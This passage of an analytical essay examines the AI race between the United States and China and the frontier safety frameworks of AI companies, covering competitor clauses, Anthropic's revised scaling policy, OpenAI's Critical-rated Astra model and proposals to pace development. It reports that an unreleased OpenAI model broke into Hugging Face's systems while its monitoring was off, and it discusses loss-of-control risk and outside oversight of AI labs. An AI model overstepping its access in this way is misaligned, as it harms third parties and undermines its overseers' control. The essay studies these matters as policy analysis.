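Even if other causes matter more, as Bradford argues, regulation can still have an effect, and she accepts that compliance costs are real, especially for smaller firms. She is also explaining a gap that built up over decades, while the race argument is about months. Regulation could be too minor to explain Europe's lag and still use up a good part of an eight-month lead. The European Commission evidently thought the burden worth reducing, since in 2025 it asked for advice on making the EU's AI Act easier for small innovators to comply with.

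The rules she studies mostly concern privacy, competition and online content, and are quite different from a requirement to test a frontier model before release. This difference limits both how much her article can reassure us about safety testing and what Vance can prove about it by pointing at Europe.

### Whether a delay loses the lead

Abiri argues that even if a rule slows developers down, this hardly matters, because leads in AI disappear quickly anyway. He cites figures from Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 24.3 points to 1.6 on MATH, a mathematics test.

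All this happened while the United States had roughly ten times China's AI computing capacity and nearly twelve times its private investment. Abiri offers several explanations. Developers keep finding cheaper methods, so the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell from $4.6 million in 2020 to about $450,000 two years later. Nearly two thirds of the foundation models released in 2023 were open, and researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs.

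These figures probably overstate how fast the lead shrank. When two models approach the maximum score on a test, the gap between their scores has to narrow, even if one model is still much better at harder tasks. The data also end in February 2025.

A more basic problem with the argument is that fast copying shows that no single advance stays exclusive for long, not that the lead itself is vanishing. A rival may match each new capability within eight months and still be eight months behind, because the leader has moved on. Abiri's evidence weakens the case for sprinting to a permanent advantage, but it also supports the concern about delay, because if leads are as short as he says, a given delay uses up a larger share of a developer's lead.

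The effect of a delay depends on whether research continues during it, as with the laboratory's four weeks of tests. If research continues and the rival moves at the same speed, a four-week wait before every release cuts an eight-month lead in available models to about seven months, and the lead stays there however many models the developers release. A rule that let companies release whenever they liked but slowed their research by 10% would set them back one month in every ten. An eight-month lead would be gone after 80 months, and a three-month lead after 30.

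A waiting period before release therefore threatens a country's lead much less than a rule that permanently slows research. The difference is smaller if companies use their newest models to build the next ones and the waiting period delays that use too.

A rival that learns by copying may also slow down when the leader does. If half of the rival's progress comes from following the leader's work, a two-month halt by the leader shortens its lead by only one month. *Against racing to AGI*, the 2025 paper on the assumptions behind racing, makes the related point that catching up is easier than advancing the frontier. Nobody knows how much of a rival's progress actually comes from copying, and that share would fall if the rival became better at original research.

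### The case that a lead brings security

One serious reason to protect the lead is that a country whose models other countries build on can shape how those countries use AI. Companies that have built a system into their daily work don't switch easily, and Microsoft alone can distribute AI to more than 400 million paid Office users. Chinese rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". If much of the world came to rely on Chinese models, those rules might influence what people outside China read.

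Another reason is that a military advantage might arrive suddenly. If AI systems improve themselves quickly, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in ability. Some analysts worry that a much more capable AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that nothing gets through. The enemy's nuclear weapons would then no longer deter an attack. This is the best answer to the claim that leads are too short to matter, because even a short lead may be enough if a country can use it to gain a permanent advantage. Abiri accepts that deregulation might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits.

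Finally, rivals may not adopt similar rules. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, complained in January 2025 that President Biden's AI order had hampered American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, similarly warned the Senate in 2023 that a pause would hand power to adversaries with different values. In terms of the race models, both men suspect that the other side will skimp on safety whatever America does.

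Abiri looks at three periods and argues that in each one, deregulation removes the tools that would reduce the danger from AI. In the near term he is mostly concerned about disinformation and cyberattacks, and the remedies he discusses are disclosure rules, legal liability and labels that record where an image came from. Over the next few years he worries about biological weapons, so he wants governments to require screening of DNA orders and evaluation of risky models. In the long term he fears systems that nobody can control.

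This is persuasive for many near-term measures, partly because they place little burden on frontier developers. For example, companies that make DNA can screen orders without delaying any AI model. But it doesn't settle harder cases, such as a long compulsory test before release.

His most interesting argument is that if a rival can steal a model soon after it is finished, being first also arms the rival, whose version may have no safeguards. His example is shaky, since he writes that the weights of Llama 3 leaked, but his source describes the 2023 leak of Meta's original LLaMA model. The reasoning still holds, and it points to an exception to the supposed conflict between safety rules and a country's lead. A rule that forced developers to protect their weights might slow them somewhat and still lengthen that lead.

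Abiri also points to past restraint, including the Chemical Weapons Convention and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists paused some genetic research and agreed on safety levels before continuing. These cases show that rules and progress can coexist, but we can learn little from either about a country that regulates alone. The convention also binds rivals, and the biologists faced much less commercial pressure than AI companies do.

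As an invented example, suppose a rule cuts the chance of an AI disaster from 10% to 6% but raises the chance that a hostile country wins from 10% to 15%. If we ignore cases where both happen, the rule is worth having as long as the rival's victory is less than 80% as bad as the disaster. Enmity in the race models is this same comparison. People who disagree about a rule may disagree about any of these numbers.

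### Three dangers of racing

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that trying to be first to build superintelligence could make the United States less secure in three ways: it might lose the race, it might provoke a war, or everyone might lose control of the technology. The paper is not about commercial competition over today's models.

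The possibility of losing a race is a weak reason for a country to stay out if its rival is racing anyway, because a country that stays out will also lose. It is a strong reason if entering would cause the rival to race. This part of the argument therefore depends on whether China is already racing.

They describe several ways AI could lead to war. Faster military AI leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis, and some states might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two countries could each believe they were stronger. And a country that saw its rival about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first, perhaps by striking data centres. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a country would attack for this reason. Leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons.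 The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from a very advanced AI. That would make a sudden victory less likely and weaken one of the main reasons for racing.

Losing control is the most important of the three dangers because it would hurt the winner too. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race tempts developers to cut corners and makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety research. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 40% saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. If that estimate is even roughly right, reaching superintelligence a few months before China would offer little protection, though the estimate is not a forecast of disaster.

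Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion from the same danger, arguing in 2024 that a healthy lead gives a country time that it can "cash in" on safety at the critical moment. This is probably the best safety argument for a lead, since it treats the lead as something to use up. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before the United States finished, that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would have safe goals. The last objection could change with an election, but it shows that the strategy requires a government willing to slow down while it is ahead.

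### Whether China is racing

In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking as if there were one. Either can encourage people to neglect safety or make conflict more likely. Ó hÉigeartaigh later went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, concluding that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues).

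They also point out that neither the United States nor China has imposed the kind of secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and that China's public statements and behaviour don't suggest a rush to superintelligence. The American government has also repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd if it believed it was in a decisive race.

China wants to lead in AI more generally. Its 2017 national plan aimed to make it the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to take the lead in core AI technologies. That is different from racing to build superintelligence, though both would involve many of the same chips and researchers. Chinese officials also discuss policy largely in private, as Abiri notes, so the lack of public statements is only modest evidence that China is not racing. An American government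 could reasonably conclude that China is competing hard but has not yet decided to gamble on superintelligence. It would then have reason to avoid pushing China into that decision.

The idea of an AI race between countries is useful to some companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, found that opponents of regulation used it against a federal data protection law, a set of antitrust reforms in 2022 and an AI accountability bill. The same argument was later used to support subsidies and other government help. OpenAI told the government that national security required letting AI companies train on copyrighted work.

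This is a good reason to check such claims carefully, but a claim can be true even if a company profits from it. Companies also don't always benefit when the government appeals to the rivalry. The AI Now Institute observes that Nvidia and Oracle have lost business because of chip export controls, which the government justifies by the same rivalry.

### What the public and experts think

Klaassen and McDonald (2026) argue in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* that the important lead is in using AI across the economy, which requires public trust. They cite the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, in which 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States and other Western democracies. On this view, safety rules help a country compete because people who think AI is unsafe will resist using it.

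The survey doesn't quite support that conclusion. Klaassen and McDonald themselves explain Chinese trust mainly by decades in which technology visibly improved people's lives, and Europeans trust AI less than the Chinese do despite Europe's stricter rules. Testing might still raise confidence, but comparing countries can't show that it does. We also can't tell from people's trust in AI what they would give up. Someone might distrust AI and still want their own country to build it before China does, or like using it and still want strict rules.

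*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants give estimates, read each other's anonymous reasons and then revise their estimates. One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", defined as developers or states racing for advantage in a way that makes unsafe releases more likely. The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030.

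The experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5 if companies and governments continued as they were. This put the risk at the top of the list, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They estimated the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics at 16.6% in this scenario, and at 7% if organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce AI risks, one of the largest drops for any risk.

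"Catastrophic" here included more than a million deaths, but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is less than private investors put into American AI in 2024. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, and Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than good general forecasters do. People already worried about AI may also have been more willing to take part. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices.

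The fall from 16.6% to 7% suggests that these experts think fairly modest measures could remove much of the danger of racing. But the question described companies and governments in general making an effort. It did not cover the situation that worries opponents of safety rules, in which one country makes the effort and its rival doesn't.

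## How company safety frameworks respond to competitors, and how well they are kept

Careful companies, like careful countries, face the problem that their rivals may not be careful. Most leading AI developers now have a frontier safety framework, a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards they will apply when a model has them. Some frameworks include a competitor clause, which lets the company relax its safeguards in response to what rivals do, or makes the safeguards conditional on what rivals do. When competition is close, the wording of this clause may matter more than the rest of the framework.

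### From general promises to thresholds

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Among other things, they promised to have experts try to misuse new models before release, to protect model weights from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Nine more companies had signed by the following summer. The commitments did not specify what a company should do if a test went badly.

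METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed that companies settle this in advance. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, it introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, followed that September. OpenAI published its own framework in December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024.

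Later that month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish frameworks by February 2025 and to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The promise made no exception for what rivals did. Twelve companies now have frameworks, by METR's count.

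### From test to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a typical example, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Its focus is "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two thresholds. In cybersecurity, a model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

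The procedure has four steps:

1. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it.
2. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads the results and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for slower studies first, such as laboratory work.
3. Staff list the ways the model could cause severe harm, choose safeguards against each, and measure how well they work.
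4. The group recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI is supposed to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

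Applying these frameworks depends largely on judgement. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a large laboratory study to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A company under pressure to release a model could resolve doubts like these in its own favour without using a competitor clause.

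### What the clauses allow

OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it within days. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 takes a different approach, and Google DeepMind's framework is vaguer than either. The table compares the three.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | OpenAI rigorously confirms that a rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high, and defends going ahead partly because rivals pose the risk anyway | No specific event; the 2025 text said that adoption might depend on what others in the field did |
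| Who decides | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the argument about rivals plays a major role | An internal governance body |
| Disclosure | Announce the change and share evidence that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's | Publish a comparison with rivals and explain how it affected the decision | Aim to tell governments about serious risks it has not dealt with |
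| Floor | Stronger than the rival's safeguards, with no meaningful rise in overall risk | At least its present protections against chemical and biological misuse | None tied to rivals in the 2025 text |

(The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.)

OpenAI's seemingly strict conditions apply only when it formally lowers its requirements. Its Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are good enough. A careless rival can therefore influence an ordinary release decision, and OpenAI does not have to disclose that influence.

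Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with a comparable model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay if necessary.
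- If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The first two apply only to "highly capable" models. For a model to qualify, Anthropic has to conclude that it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that AI has probably helped double the pace of progress.

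If such models exist, the race is close, and one competitor is careless, neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies, because Anthropic has no lead and not every competitor has strong safeguards. This is roughly the situation in which the race models predict the least safety. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to whoever is running the company at the time.

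Google DeepMind published the latest version of its framework in April 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that a governance body must approve a written safety case before broad release. It also reports Google DeepMind's view that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the whole industry adopts them. That view could justify a competitor clause, but outsiders can learn little from it about when Google DeepMind would use one. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, found that the framework had improved overall but called the new governance section thin.

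Under Meta's 2025 framework, rivals' releases could matter earlier, when the company assessed whether a model crossed a risk threshold. The thresholds depended on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a dangerous model might fall below them once someone else had released an equally dangerous one.

### How two identical clauses can lower safeguards

Suppose laboratories A and B both promise safeguards worth 80 points out of 100, and both have OpenAI's clause. A releases first, with the full 80. Some of A's safeguards are hard to see from outside, so B rates A at only 70. Under the clause, B then lowers its own safeguards to 71, just above what it believes A has.

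B's safeguards are equally hard to see, so A rates them at 61 and gives its next model 62. B then gives its next model 53, and A follows with 44. The level of safeguards has fallen by nearly half, though each laboratory believes it has stayed more careful than the other.

The condition about overall risk might not prevent these cuts. If every lost point raises the chance of a serious attack by 0.1 percentage points, each nine-point cut raises it by 0.9 percentage points. A laboratory that ignores any increase below one percentage point would approve all four cuts, although together they add 3.6 percentage points.

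Accurate ratings would prevent this. B would have seen that A's safeguards were worth 80 and would have had no reason to use the clause. Even if A had broken its promise and released at 70, B could have gone no lower than 71, and A would then have had to stay above 71 to use the clause itself. OpenAI's requirement to be "more protective than the other AI developer" is therefore valuable if someone can measure protection reliably. An outside assessor with access to both laboratories would measure it better than either laboratory guessing about the other.

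Two changes in wording would limit the fall even when the ratings are wrong. One is an absolute floor of 60. The other is to compare each cut with the original 80 instead of with the last release, which would stop the fall at 71, because a second cut would bring the total increase in risk to 1.8 percentage points.

Companies already use a fixed comparison of this kind for capabilities. OpenAI measures some dangerous abilities against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic measures one of its weapons thresholds against a world with only the AI models of 2023. Because these baselines are fixed, a rival's latest release can't make a model look harmless. Neither company uses a fixed baseline for its safeguards.

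Anthropic's present wording creates a different problem, because neither laboratory has to go first. Suppose both have safeguards worth 60 and would raise them to 80 given strong evidence that the other had done so. Both may stay at 60. Anthropic's promise to match a competitor's good safeguards, if they are no more burdensome for Anthropic than for the competitor, could help, but only after one laboratory has raised its safeguards.

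### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise publicly that it would not train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, show that this promise always had an exception, which at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to stop. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception considerably. The new version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then press the US government to act.

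This exception was in a footnote. Many people took the promise to pause as binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| If adequate safeguards aren't ready | Implied promise to pause, subject to the exception | No general promise to pause |
| Security strong enough to stop theft by other states | Planned for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
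| First threshold for automated AI research | A model that could do an entry-level researcher's job | A model that could double the pace of AI progress |
| Reporting | Mostly about individual models | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and public safety goals that are not binding |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including the filters that block dangerous questions about biology. The main change is that, for future safeguards, Anthropic now begins with weaker ones and will add more if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. Previously, it would begin with strong safeguards and might lower them if rivals did less.

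Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement: the tests were too ambiguous to persuade anyone else that a threshold had been crossed, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards it expected to need might be impossible for one company to provide. For example, RAND, a US research organisation, considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible" and thinks achieving it will probably require help from the national security community.

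These reasons rest on a collective-action argument that if Anthropic stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". However, Anthropic concedes in its own policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in anticipation of a problem.

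The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet do an entry-level researcher's job. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that this ability was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". The rewrite then removed the threshold. Anthropic still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, so it was not simply avoiding the work, but outsiders could reasonably be uncomfortable with the timing.

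Williams and Freund argue that without a promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They warn that other companies that copied its framework may weaken theirs without adding the new reports. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that outside review of its risk reports is required only in narrow circumstances. If the underlying problem is collective action, they argue, Anthropic ought to push harder for regulation than it has.

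They also point out that an actual pause would have been a believable signal of serious danger and might have prompted others to act. Anthropic leaves this possibility out of its argument by treating its rivals' behaviour as fixed. In race models in which companies can stop, one company's restraint can be worthwhile because its rivals notice and follow.

The AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, describes a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up development and faster development weakens commitments. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks the policy always focused on future catastrophes at the expense of harms that current models cause, so for her the pause was never the main issue.

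Despite their objections, Williams and Freund ended up more positive than they began. They had never thought Anthropic would pause. To keep its promise without pausing, Anthropic would have had to use the exception, and it would have had a strong incentive to claim that its model added little risk. Williams and Freund prefer a company that is honest about what it will do.

That is a fair defence of dropping an empty promise, but a less convincing one of the reasoning that replaced it. If five companies each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, each can truthfully say that stopping alone would leave four fifths of the risk in place. If all five accept this argument, the chance stays at 5%. Anthropic has at least agreed to say publicly when it considers the total risk high. In April 2026 it also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it appropriate,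 and in November it chose to delay training its next model.

### The November statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. They also wrote that Anthropic uses "safety branding" to attract investors and employees, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests.

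The Center for AI Safety led the effort. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that it had more than 1,000 signatories within a week. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the mathematician Peter Scholze. Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence is likely to kill everyone, signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed up AI. A few signatories run or helped found other AI companies.

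The charge that Anthropic quietly weakened its pledges is largely right about the weakening, as it applies to future models. The word "quietly" is harder to defend, because Anthropic announced the February rewrite and explained it at length, although it did much less to publicise the exception it widened in 2024. The signatories single out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safe company. They say its rivals are racing too, and do not claim that Anthropic is more dangerous than they are.

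Later that month, Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He accepts that there is "a real tension" in it, because leading the field gives Anthropic more influence over other companies but also speeds the field up. He says the company has made many mistakes, but has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Whether his defence succeeds depends on how much Anthropic really influences other companies.

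### Whether there is a race to the top

Amodei calls his theory of this influence the "Race to the Top". In this theory, Anthropic adopts a responsible practice that attracts talented people. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He writes that "almost without fail" those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Sometimes customers and the media have a similar effect.

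This is his own recollection, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion, but some of the record supports him. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's. In a footnote to its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledges that two of its new internal reports parallel Anthropic's. Some companies have added biological-weapons filters like Anthropic's, and California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frameworks by law. But recruits weren't the only influence. The Seoul summit pushed companies to publish frameworks, so we don't know how many would have done so anyway.

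Copying can also weaken safeguards, because companies that look to each other for good practice will see each other's loopholes too. The version of Anthropic's policy that OpenAI acknowledged had the wider exception for competitors, and OpenAI added its own competitor clause six months later. OpenAI may have reached the idea independently, however, and its floor is stricter than anything in Anthropic's exception.

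Jacob Coxon's case suggests a limit to the argument about recruits, because researchers can reward the more careful company only if they can see a difference between companies. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He said both companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). He evidently did not see enough of a difference between them, though one resignation is weak evidence about thousands of hiring decisions.

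Cost seems to explain much of the pattern. The most widely adopted practices are documents, reports and filters, and Anthropic says it could afford its current safeguards. Security against hostile states and keeping promises to pause would cost far more, and Anthropic has retreated from both. The company in the earlier example ended up $50 million worse off by waiting four more weeks to finish testing, so a reputation for care would have to bring in more than that to change its decision.

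A reputation for safety can be very valuable. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its share sale, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Amodei and his critics agree that such a reputation attracts employees and customers or investors. But if people can't tell how careful a company is, it can profit from the reputation without doing the expensive work, and its rivals then have no reason to do that work either.

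### What companies did when the rules applied

The most demanding test of these frameworks so far came in August 2026, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had Critical cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expanded its testing, paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, and slowed development, as its framework required. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first Critical model and said the model needed stronger safeguards.

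OpenAI therefore held back its leading model during a close race because of a rule it had written for itself. This is the best evidence against the view that frameworks are only for show. The interruption was short, however. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI paused one kind of training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. The company also began rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because models were reaching thresholds that had once been hypothetical.

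The other reason for the rewrite was an accident during testing, in which a different unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model because, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A framework built mainly around the decision to release a model offers little protection against damage the model does before release.

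OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory in its most advanced reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores for its attempts. It says this requires about 20% more computing. This is a rare public measurement of the resources a safety measure takes, which could not be derived from the race models. A company with a fixed number of chips could therefore do about 17% less of this training. That would matter in a close race, but it applies only to part of development, and the company may find methods that need less computing.

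Anthropic's known lapses are smaller. In October 2024 it reported finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had encouraged rushed work.

In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves those safeguards had to stop. It argued that theft by a few employees added little to the dangers in question. Each change has a plausible explanation, but a company that can revise its rules just before they apply will rarely have to break them, so asking whether it has kept its commitments is less useful than it sounds.

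### What the scores measure

Several groups have tried to score companies more systematically. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

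A zero here means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of the measures they were looking for, not necessarily that a company's weights were easy to steal. A company with good security may not have disclosed it, perhaps to avoid helping attackers, and an impressive description could have come from a company with poor security.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can be deadly. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices already present in the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%, so much of the shortfall came from companies not adopting what a competitor had already done, which counts against the idea of a race to the top. Most companies also did not specify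 the capabilities that would make them pause development.

These scores measure the quality of the promises, and a company could score well and then ignore its framework. It could also improve its record of keeping promises by making fewer of them. When Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, it lowered the quality of its commitments but made them easier to keep.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, has a panel of outside experts grade companies from A to F on both their promises and their practice. The panel uses public information and the companies' answers to a survey. In the Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, Anthropic and OpenAI received the best overall grade, a C+. The Institute judged that even the strongest companies lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight.

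The newest edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because it has a broader set of tests and works with a range of outside testers. Meta rose from sixth to fourth overall, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France all failed. Mistral came last although it is based in the European Union, which regulates AI safety more than most places do. The reviewers noted that several companies had reversed earlier bans on military use.

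Mistral objected in a statement to Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users can build in their own safety controls. The objection is fair for customers who want such controls, but a criminal who downloads the model can leave them out. The Institute is not neutral either, since its founder, Max Tegmark, later signed the statement against Anthropic.

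Public documents would not have revealed OpenAI's most serious failure of 2026 in advance, because outsiders could read its framework and test results but could not discover that monitoring was switched off for one unreleased model. Outsiders also cannot check how a company's leaders resolved an ambiguous test, or what its most capable internal models are already doing. Anthropic has promised a roughly annual third-party review, but the reviewer will check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether those procedures made its models safe. Anthropic has also begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as employees. A White House accord in September 2026 advocated similar steps across the industry.

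## Slowing frontier development without giving up a national lead

A frontier safety framework can make one company stop, but its rivals can continue. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for pacing, deliberately improving frontier models more slowly than they could, without halting development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that if companies did this together, they would keep their commercial advantage and the United States would keep its lead over China. Whether he is right depends on how long that lead is, how much of it a slowdown would use up, and how much time safety research needs.

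In July, employees at several of the companies had already signed a letter asking for government support to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, takes that letter as its starting point in *How to pace the US frontier*.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which alarmed him because he thought more capable agents with similar faults could cause catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

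He does not think a slowdown would have helped in 2023. Models then could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers have plenty to study in today's models. He believes companies could greatly reduce the risk if they spent an extra year or two on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend).

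His plan has three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators: each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
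2. Coordination among democracies: frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei would keep restrictions on chip sales to China in the meantime.

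Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately. They matter for pacing because a promise to slow down means little to rivals that can't check whether it is being kept. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute.

But competition limits what evaluators can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR reports that Anthropic let it share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, but a rival deciding whether to slow down would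 have to trust METR's judgement.

### The November principles

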